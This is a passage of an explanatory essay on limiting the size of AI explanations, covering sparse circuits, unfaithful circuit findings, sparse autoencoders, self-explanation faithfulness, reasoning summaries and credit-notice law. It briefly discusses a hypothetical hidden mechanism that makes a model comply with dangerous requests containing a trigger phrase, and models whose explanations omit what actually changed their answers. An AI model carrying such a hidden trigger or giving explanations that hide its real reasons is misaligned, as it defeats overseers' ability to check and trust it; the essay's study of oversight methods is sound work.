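Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because their nonzero weights are scattered among zeros and chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks, and about 60 trillion otherwise. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this "a terrible cost" that his team puts up with because the circuits are so clean.

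The method has also not scaled. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as a challenge.

One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two side by side with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They then edited the sparse model's activations to represent a string's opening quotation mark as single instead of double, and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

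They also say that their ablation test is imperfect. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, has two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with any value it takes on other text must not affect performance either. The circuits don't fully pass this test. The ablation test applies an easier version of the second requirement, because it replaces the node's value with its average, which is a single, fairly harmless value.

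### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English sentences and found that this weakness matters a lot. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked understandable, but some of them did not describe what the network was doing.

In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. A limit of 50 nodes would have allowed both circuits.

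This can happen because pruning searches a huge number of combinations. Among thousands of nodes, some small group may produce almost any result once everything around it is switched off.

Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. Drori pruned the model only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model also got 81% right when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender sentences because they used the opposite of the second name's gender. Checking size and loss could not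 distinguish these circuits from the ones that used the first name.

Some nodes also changed their role. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but it didn't do so in the full network.

Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't aim only for the smallest circuit at a given loss. For example, Drori had replaced missing activations with zeros instead of averages because this gave smaller circuits. Averages might have been more faithful, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of ten. A researcher who commented on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Drori adds that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence of whether sparse training is worthwhile.

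Another commenter suggested a tougher test. The developer chooses which nodes to keep, and an opponent then chooses which of the others to switch off to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because the missing parts happen to cancel out would fail. The opponent needs some restrictions, or it could also break good circuits by exploiting random noise.

Tools for larger models can have a similar problem. Cross-layer transcoders replace parts of a network with simpler ones that are easier to trace. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, tested them on a small logical model whose true mechanism was known. The transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the same outputs but hid the intermediate reasoning. A limit on the number of steps in a circuit would favor these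 shortened versions.

### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one nonzero weight to zero and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed, without choosing a task first. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 short conditions describing those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

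They tested each condition by switching the weight off everywhere except where the condition held. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and that restoring it only where the condition holds lowers the loss by 0.0009. The condition then accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. To pass, a condition had to hold for at most half of the text and account for at least 75% of the effect, and the places where it didn't hold had to account for no more than 25%. In the strictest version, the condition also had to do well on average over ten fresh samples of text.

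| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass on ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the difference between sparse and dense models is much larger when measured on fresh samples. Nearly all of the apparent success with dense models came from conditions that fitted one batch of text by chance. An overseer who accepted explanations tested only on the developer's own examples would have missed this.

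Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have a simple role that these conditions can't express, since a condition about nearby tokens can't easily capture meaning or long-range structure. A condition that passes shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. The study also complicates measuring a circuit's size by counting its nodes. One neuron seemed simply to detect numbers, but each of its nine input weights had a separate condition, such as one-digit numbers or two-digit numbers. Fully describing this single node therefore takes nine conditions.

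### Limiting the number of active features

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding features in models that are already trained. An autoencoder approximates the activations at one point in a network as a combination of features from a long list, often tens of thousands, with only a few active at a time. Whoever trains the autoencoder decides how many features are active on average, so a cap on active features is easy to state and check.

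A tight cap changes what the features mean. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active whenever "short" appears, but the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by adding the information "starts with S" to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the count falls although nothing has become simpler. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

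Researchers reproduced absorption in a small artificial example. A general feature was present in 25% of cases and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With the correct features, an average of 0.30 features would be active per case. With absorption, the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active, so it misses a fifth of the cases it seems to cover. It is active in only 20% of cases, and the average falls to 0.25.

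The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed off for "short". When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the model lost the information that the word starts with S. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the number of active features or the total number of features did not eliminate it.

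A feature that misses a spelling does no harm, but Chanin and colleagues point out that people may want to use such features to detect bias or deception. In a bank's network, a feature that seemed to mark newcomers might not activate for those from one country, and its label would not show this.

Features can also blend into each other. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that could use 11 features at a time learned all 50 correctly. When it could use only five, every feature it learned was a mixture of features that tend to occur together. The autoencoder also mixed in negative amounts of features that rarely occur together, as if the feature for French poetry contained a little "not Harry Potter".

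With a limit of five, the mixed features had a lower reconstruction error than the correct ones (2.73 against 4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the limit is below the true number, training moves away from the correct features even if it starts from them. A fidelity floor would not help an overseer here, because the wrong explanation has the higher fidelity. Too high a limit also causes mixing, but many features remain correct.

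In two real language models, features were most useful for classifying text when about 200 were active per token. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100. The best number depends on the purpose, though. In the absorption study, first-letter features in one of the same models were cleanest with about 25 to 100 features active per token, depending on the layer. Using 200 features per token also makes an explanation long, since a 500-token document would have 100,000 feature activations at a single layer.

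Another option is to build the limit into the network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. The model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model with the same loss, but its neurons were easier to describe. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict when that neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 60% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing.

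Its circuits were small too. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons reproduce 95% of that figure. In 14 of 15 further examples, the circuit met the same standard with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12. But each circuit explains only one prediction on one sentence, which is more like explaining one refused loan than explaining a lending policy.

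Korznikov and colleagues knew the model's true units, so they also used it to test autoencoders. Even with the limit set to the correct number, eight, the autoencoder's features matched the true units poorly, with an average similarity of 0.47, where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's computation instead of only reconstructing its output, scored 0.71.

Neurons may be a reasonable unit for limiting circuit size. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that represent a given concept, autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. Another advantage of a cap on neurons is that the developer can't redefine them after training.

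### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Ablation tests can mislead because they try only some ways of switching off the rest of the network, whereas a mathematical proof has to cover the worst case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small networks to prove that the networks were accurate, and measured the length of each proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

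The researchers trained 151 one-layer networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. They all learned the same method, in which an attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and then copies the number with the most weight.

A computer can prove the network's accuracy by trying all 16.8 million possible inputs, without anyone understanding how the network works. Understanding the network makes shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of operations a computer needs to check it.

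| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into parts and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation and approximate the rest | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the mathematical tricks | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The network's real accuracy is the same in every row. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The last two rows show that a clumsy proof can produce a weak guarantee, just as clumsy software can produce a poor ten-leaf tree.

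The strength of the guarantee also depended on the quality of the explanation. Some of the shorter proofs assume that the weight a number gets depends only on its size. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger where this assumption was more accurate.

The main obstacle is noise, the small errors that every simplification leaves. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but a proof must allow for the worst possible combination unless somebody can show why it doesn't occur. In one case, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem probably gets worse with more layers, and these networks had only one. The method also requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "an honest reply".

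### Scoring circuits at many sizes

An overseer doesn't have to settle on one size. Mueller and colleagues test each circuit-finding method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a network's edges to all of them. For each circuit C in a network N, they compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is how strongly the network favors the right answer over a wrong one, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the full network favors the right answer by 4 points, the circuit by 3 and the ablated network by 0, then f is 0.75. They plot f against size and calculate two scores. One is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which rewards circuits that match the network, including its mistakes. An overseer would normally want the second.

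These scores are better for comparing methods than for setting a limit. Circuits with more than 10% of the edges take up 90% of the horizontal axis, while those with less than 1% of the edges take up less than 1% of it. A method could therefore score well without finding any circuit small enough for a person to read. The curve itself is more useful for setting a limit because it shows what a developer would lose at each circuit size.

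The curve also depends on the method, and methods are improving, so a limit that looks impossible to meet one year may be easy to meet the next. In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, four teams submitted ten methods across two tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports notable gains, especially from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effect was unstable.

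A circuit that scores well on one version of a task may not score well on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, that complete sentences with the right person's name. With one common method, a circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. Because the circuit was poor even on two-person sentences, the drop is weak evidence about how good circuits generalize. A circuit found on a version of the task about letters scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, so the method had missed a better circuit for them.

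### A circuit target for a frontier model

A rule that a developer must "explain the model in at most 1,000 edges" can't sensibly apply to a whole frontier model in late 2026. Each circuit described here covers one narrow task or a single prediction in a small network. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behavior in more capable models to be extremely large, and they admit that some behavior may have no simple description. In a comment on Gao's 2025 post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it might scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

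Requiring frontier models to be sparse isn't realistic either. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion at the ratio Gao and colleagues give, assuming the method worked at that scale.

A size limit could make sense for a single, well-defined behavior. An overseer might ask a developer to explain, using at most 200 neurons, how a model decides to refuse requests for help with weapons. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest training a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model, but only on a narrow and important subject such as refusal or deception. The limit would apply to a circuit in the sparse model, and the developer would have to show that changes to the circuit have the expected effect on the frontier model. So far, the evidence that this works comes from two tests on a four-layer network.

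Developers can already trace circuits in production models for individual prompts, although Gao and colleagues note that the leading method doesn't fully explain what attention heads do. Limiting the size of each trace would make it easier to read, but the trace still wouldn't show how the model processes other prompts.

Whatever the size limit, the overseer should test the circuit on inputs that the developer didn't use to find it. The bracket circuit passed this kind of test, but many of Drori's circuits failed it. The developer could also use the circuit to predict which inputs the model will get wrong, and the overseer could then check those predictions by running the full model.

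No circuit target can establish that a model lacks another, hidden mechanism. When Korznikov and colleagues removed the 11 neurons that were enough to predict "eat", the rest of the network still gave the word about 20% of its original probability. Likewise, a developer could submit a small, accurate circuit for how a model refuses dangerous requests, while a part of the network outside that circuit made the model comply with those containing a particular phrase.

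## Limits on the length of written explanations

An overseer of a language model is most likely to receive explanations as text, because nobody can yet draw a small circuit for a frontier model's decision to refuse a loan, but the model will generate a written explanation if asked. Sometimes the text is a self-explanation, which consists of model-generated reasons for the model's own answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company may show only a summary. A developer may also condense a safety report of several hundred pages into two or three.

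Words are easy to count, and lawmakers already set page limits and require concise writing. But fidelity is harder to measure for text than for decision rules, because someone has to read the text and work out what decisions it implies before an overseer can compare them with the model's.

### Predicting the next answer

One test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 language models. ("Faithfulness" is the usual word for fidelity in research on language models.) Each model answered a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained its choice. The researchers then took a real record that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models predicted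 the first model's answer to the new question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to about 82%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

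The explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced them with explanations that models from other families wrote for the same answers, scores fell by two to four points. But in 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

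The score also depends on the reader. The two strongest predictors gained about five points of accuracy from explanations, and the other three gained 11 or 12. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same, and correcting this error accounted for part of the gain. An overseer comparing two explanations therefore has to use the same readers and the same altered questions for both.

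People may gain less from explanations than software does. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 people a similar task. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

### Naming what changed the answer

Another test changes one detail in a question and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions. One question described an older man sweeping the ground while somebody entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. A large Qwen model answered that the text didn't provide enough information to tell. With "greyish" added before "building", the model switched to "yes", and its explanation didn't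 mention the color.

The original version of this test measures only how often explanations mention inserted words that changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore prefer scores that also penalize mentions of words that made no difference, such as the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

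But this correlation favors short explanations, because few inserted words change the model's answer. On one data set, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 inserted words change an answer. Short explanations mention 8 of these 20 words and 49 of the 980 that don't. Long explanations mention 18 of the 20 and 490 of the 980. The correlation is 0.21 for the short explanations and 0.11 for the long ones, although the short ones leave out 12 of the words that change an answer and the long ones only two. An overseer looking for a hidden reason would probably prefer the long ones.

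Siegel and colleagues propose a score that covers several lengths at once. They asked each model for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each instruction, they plotted the share of decisive words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 means they separate decisive words from irrelevant ones perfectly. The points on the curve would also show an overseer how many more decisive words explanations leave out under a tighter limit. Within each model family, larger models generally scored higher. Training models to follow instructions let users control the length of explanations, but didn't clearly make the models better at separating decisive words from irrelevant ones.

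### From one word to seven hundred

The tightest limit is a single word. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied models that judged whether short messages were positive or negative. They hid each word in turn and recorded which one mattered most to the model's verdict. Hiding that word reversed the verdict only 30% of the time for the larger of two models and 34% for the smaller. No one-word explanation could do much better, so if explanations were limited to one word and tested by whether hiding that word reverses the verdict, most would fail however hard the developer tried.

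Before training, hiding the one word the larger model named reversed its verdict 14% of the time. After Doi and colleagues trained it on the most influential words, the figure rose to 25.5%. The improvement carried over to longer explanations, although the model had trained only on single words. When it could list as many words as it liked, hiding the list reversed the verdict 23% of the time before training and 43.5% after.

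Longer lists have an unfair advantage in this test because hiding most of a message is likely to change any verdict. Doi and colleagues therefore also compared lists of the same length, and the improvement held at every length. When the model had to blank out words in the message or rewrite it to get the opposite verdict, the improvement did not hold at every length. Both models were small and dated from 2023, but the result suggests that a developer could train a model to meet a tight budget without making its longer explanations worse.

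*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested word limits on written descriptions of 2,240 features that sparse autoencoders had found inside language models. When the instructions set a limit of 15, 30 or 60 words, the descriptions averaged 23, 29 and 35 words, and their accuracy on a ranking test was 57.3%, 58.9% and 60.2%. Quadrupling the limit made the descriptions only about 50% longer and improved accuracy by about three percentage points. Under the 15-word limit, the average description was eight words too long, so an overseer has to count the words to enforce a limit.

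A word limit also removes content as well as padding. In *Beyond Truncation* (2026), the instruction "Be concise" made the answers of three models 36–50% shorter, but the models wrote different answers with less in them. The paper compares these answers with a crude baseline, the original answer cut off at the same length. An overseer could use a similar baseline to judge a developer's two-page summary, which should tell a reader more than the first two pages of the full report.

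More text doesn't reliably help either. Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that Qwen models gave to users, which averaged 135 words, with the models' full reasoning, which averaged 722. The short explanations were better for predicting the models' answers. This may be because the researchers asked for the important features in the explanations but not in the reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that cutting the reasoning to 135 words would help.

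For eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations helped the predictor slightly less when the model had reasoned for longer. The correlations were close to zero (−0.018 to −0.061), and hard questions may both lengthen the reasoning and make the model harder to predict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), which gave language models explanations as part of worked examples, found no clear link between length and usefulness. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's answers easier to predict, but it does give an outside monitor more text in which to spot misbehavior, an opportunity that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

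### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Companies often decide how much of a model's reasoning outsiders can read, and someone who sees only a summary can't check what it leaves out. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed companies' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave its customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's display settings included one that showed a summary and one that showed no reasoning at all, which was the default for some models.

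Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether a summary helps people judge an answer. They recruited high-school graduates and asked each to judge eight answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Most people at that level can't solve these problems. Each group had 25 people and saw something different alongside the answers.

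| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60.4% |

(The share of wrong answers rejected follows from the other two columns, because half of the answers were wrong.)

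The full reasoning mainly made people more willing to accept answers, and they caught slightly fewer mistakes with it than with the summary. An overseer who looks only at the last column would miss this, because the full reasoning looks better there. Only arguments on both sides clearly raised the share of mistakes caught, which suggests that a short text should include some reasons to doubt the answer. Palod and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

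The groups were small enough that the four-point difference between the summary and the full reasoning, about eight judgments out of 200, could easily be chance. A small OpenAI model wrote the summaries from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, so the results may not apply to the summaries that companies write for their own products.

### Why short answers can look more faithful

Many automatic tests split a text into claims and measure the share that are correct. This favors short texts. An explanation whose only claim is correct scores 100%, while one with nine correct claims out of ten scores 90%, even though it tells the reader far more.

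*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) measured this effect with a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same 50 questions under three instructions about length, then scored each of its own answers by the share of claims that the documents supported. Levy and colleagues adjusted the scores for length by fitting a single trend between the score and the logarithm of the number of tokens across all 150 answers, then removing the part of each score that the trend predicted.

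| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Raw score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Answer in detail | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The detailed answers went from last place to first. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, they contained nearly five times as many supported claims and about 12 times as many unsupported claims as the one-sentence answers. Whether the extra supported claims are worth the extra unsupported ones depends on how easily the reader can check a claim.

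The reversal is a good reason to distrust raw scores, but weak evidence that detailed answers are better. There were only 50 answers per group, and the groups differed so much in length that the adjustment relies largely on extrapolation. Using a single trend for all the groups also fits the data badly, because length barely correlated with score within the two shorter groups (about −0.06 in each) but correlated much more strongly among the detailed answers (−0.46). The test also measured whether documents supported the answers, not whether an explanation matches a model's real reasons.

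An overseer can avoid the problem by asking for both the share of the explanation's claims that are true and the share of the important facts that it includes. To measure the second, the overseer must list those facts beforehand. A developer can raise the first share by writing less, but this tends to lower the second.

### One refusal in 40 words and in 200

Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan and has to explain the decision in 40 words:

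> We refused your loan because your repayments would take 41% of your income, above our usual limit of 35%, and because you missed two card payments last year. A smaller loan or a better payment record would improve your chances.

With 200 words, it might write this instead:

> We refused your loan mainly because the repayments would take 41% of your income, above our usual limit of 35%. You also missed two card payments last year, but you have paid on time since, so this had little effect. The limit rises to 45% for people who have had a credit record in this country for at least three years, but yours covers only 14 months. If you had a three-year record and the same finances, we would have approved the loan. We did not count your eleven years of credit history abroad, because our system cannot process foreign records. We counted only half of your overtime pay, because it varies from month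 to month. Counting all of it would have brought the repayments down to 38% of your income, still too high. We would have approved a loan 15% smaller over the same period. We are less sure of this decision than of most, because our system has data on few applicants with short records here and long ones abroad, and its predictions for them have been wrong more often than average. You can ask a member of our staff to consider your foreign records.

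The short version keeps the general rule but drops the exception, the bank's doubts about its own decision, the foreign records it ignored and the option of a review. The bank could give this explanation to almost anyone it refuses for high repayments. The missed payments stay in because they sound like a reason, but without the remark that they had little effect, they look as important as the income limit.

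A reader of the short version would correctly predict that the bank would refuse the applicant even if the applicant had missed no payments, since the repayments would still exceed 35% of income. But the reader would wrongly predict that the bank would also refuse someone with the same finances and a ten-year local record. The short version could therefore do well on a prediction test that never varies how long applicants have lived in the country. It hides the bank's treatment of newcomers for the same reason that the five-rule summary did.

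Readers are also unlikely to notice the gap. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers inserted errors into chains of reasoning and had people read them. People both missed the error and relied heavily on the reasoning in 27.5% of trials when the error was an omission, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for made-up statements.

The long version isn't ideal either. It takes the applicant longer to find out that a loan 15% smaller would succeed, which may be the most useful fact in it. If the limit had to stay at 40 words, the bank could do better by choosing different facts:

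> Repayments would take 41% of your income. Our limit is 35%, or 45% with a three-year credit record in this country. We ignored your foreign record. We would approve a loan 15% smaller, and staff can review this decision.

This version is also about 40 words long, but it reveals the rule about newcomers. So an overseer who sets a tight word limit should also specify what the explanation must cover, such as any exception that would have changed the result.

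### A word limit or a layered document

An overseer can avoid some of these choices by asking for a layered document, which has a short top layer with links to the full text. The bank could put the last version at the top and link each sentence to the details. A developer could do the same with a safety report. For example, the top layer might say that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, while a table on page 214 shows that it refuses only 60% of those in one language. Under a plain word limit, the developer might never submit that table, but in a layered document the 99% figure would link to it.

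But readers may not click the links to the lower layers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites earlier research in which people given selected passages worked faster than people who searched the full text, but were more likely to miss key information. A reader who stops at the top layer is in the same position as a reader of a short summary, except that the links may give a false impression that somebody has checked the rest.

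| | Word limit alone | Layered document |
|---|---|---|
| Facts left out of the short text | The overseer may never see them | They remain in the full text |
| Time needed | Low and predictable | Depends on how many links the reader follows |
| Checking a claim | Requires a separate request to the developer | The reader follows the link |
| Main weakness | The developer chooses what to omit | The reader may see only the top layer |

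Following the links can take much less time than reading everything. Reading a 100,000-word safety report at 238 words a minute takes about seven hours. If the top layer links to 30 passages of 200 words each, reading them all takes about 25 minutes. AI tools can search the rest of the report.

The top layer still needs a word limit, or it will grow until it is no easier to read than the full text. It also needs a test of what it omits. The overseer could write 20 questions from the full report, including some about the worst results, and give them to people who have read only the top layer. If most of these readers think the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in every language, the developer has to move the 60% figure to the top and cut something else to make room.

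## Limits on reasons in credit, data protection and AI law

American lenders already face something close to a complexity budget when they write to customers. When a credit score counts against an applicant, federal law limits how many of the factors behind the score the lender must list. Official guidance also discourages long lists of reasons for refusing credit. European law requires explanations to be concise but leaves courts to decide what "concise" means.

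### Four factors and four reasons

Two American laws apply to most refusals of credit. One, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers decisions based on records from credit bureaus, the companies that track how people repay their debts. A lender that used a credit score in refusing a loan must tell the applicant the score, the key factors that lowered it and the range of possible scores. According to the Federal Reserve's *Adverse Action Disclosures*, a guide for bank examiners, the lender may list at most four key factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries, meaning how often lenders have asked to see the person's record. The same limit applies if the lender grants the loan on materially worse terms than many of its customers get.

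The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, concerns the lender's decision rather than the score. A lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the CFPB advises in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

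Completeness overrides that advice when the two conflict. Under the same commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, so a lender with five principal reasons has to list all five. The limit on key factors has no such exception, so a sixth factor is left out however much it lowered the score.

The two lists serve different purposes, so one letter can contain both. In 2011 some lenders asked to print a single list when the key factors and the reasons were the same. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) rejected the request because a credit denial may also depend on things outside the score, such as income or employment. A letter that follows both rules can therefore have nine items, five factors and four reasons, some of them repeated. An overseer who wants a short document has to limit the whole document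 as well as each list.

The strict limit on key factors also doesn't cover every model, and it is less likely to apply to models that use a wider range of information about an applicant. A bank's own score counts as a "credit score" if it uses only information from credit bureaus. If the model also uses other information, such as the applicant's savings, the law generally doesn't treat its output as a credit score. The bank then has to give reasons for the refusal but doesn't have to list key factors for that score.

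### Where the number came from

The advice about four reasons goes back to the Federal Reserve's staff commentary of 1985. The current commentary repeats it in one sentence, without citing a study or giving an argument. Four happens to match Cowan's limit for immediate memory, but the commentary doesn't mention memory research.

Congress wrote the limit on key factors into the Fair Credit Reporting Act. At first it applied only to disclosures to people who asked for their own scores, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended it to refusal letters. When the Federal Reserve revised its model letters in 2011, several lenders asked to list only the factors that had substantially affected the score. They argued that a full list of four was expensive to produce and would confuse customers. Another commenter wanted lenders to list every factor. The Federal Reserve replied that the statute required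 lenders to disclose the top four, whether or not their effect was substantial.

On that reading, "up to four" means exactly four. If a bankruptcy lowers an applicant's score by 90 points and the next three factors lower it by one point each, the lender still lists all four, and the applicant may spend months fixing the minor ones. Someone with an excellent score may likewise receive a list of four "problems" that barely matter.

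The fifth factor exists because Congress required lenders to disclose the number of inquiries whenever it is a key factor, even if it isn't among the top four. The requirement is unrelated to how much people can read. Lenders objected that a count outside the top four has only a marginal effect and might confuse people, but the Federal Reserve again pointed to the statute.

The limit of four still seems to have been a reasonable, practical judgment about customers reading a letter, but those readers have a narrow task. The notice about worse loan terms exists mainly so that people will check their credit records and correct mistakes, and a few pointers are enough for that. A regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of applications has a different task, and 40 years of use is not enough reason to adopt the same limit for it.

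### Four reasons out of 300 inputs

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

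Consider an invented bank that adds up points for 300 inputs and approves anyone who scores at least 640. An applicant scores 615. These are the six inputs that matter most:

| Input | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall by the first method | Shortfall by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 24 | 17 | 14 | 7 |
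| Card balances | 9 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| Recent loan applications | 6 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Debt relative to income | 12 | 20 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| Savings | 5 | 11 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Overdraft use | 4 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 8 |

The bank may use either method to choose the four reasons. The first method gives missed payments, card balances, recent loan applications and debt. The second gives debt, savings, card balances and overdraft use. Only debt and card balances appear on both lists, and missed payments, the top reason by the first method, isn't on the second list.

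Suppose that people just above the pass mark average 645 points. Compared with them, the applicant lost 120 points on 184 inputs and gained 90 on the other 116, which gives 645 − 120 + 90 = 615. The first method's four reasons account for 14 + 11 + 9 + 8 = 42 of the 120 lost points, or 35%, so the letter leaves out the reasons for the other 65%.

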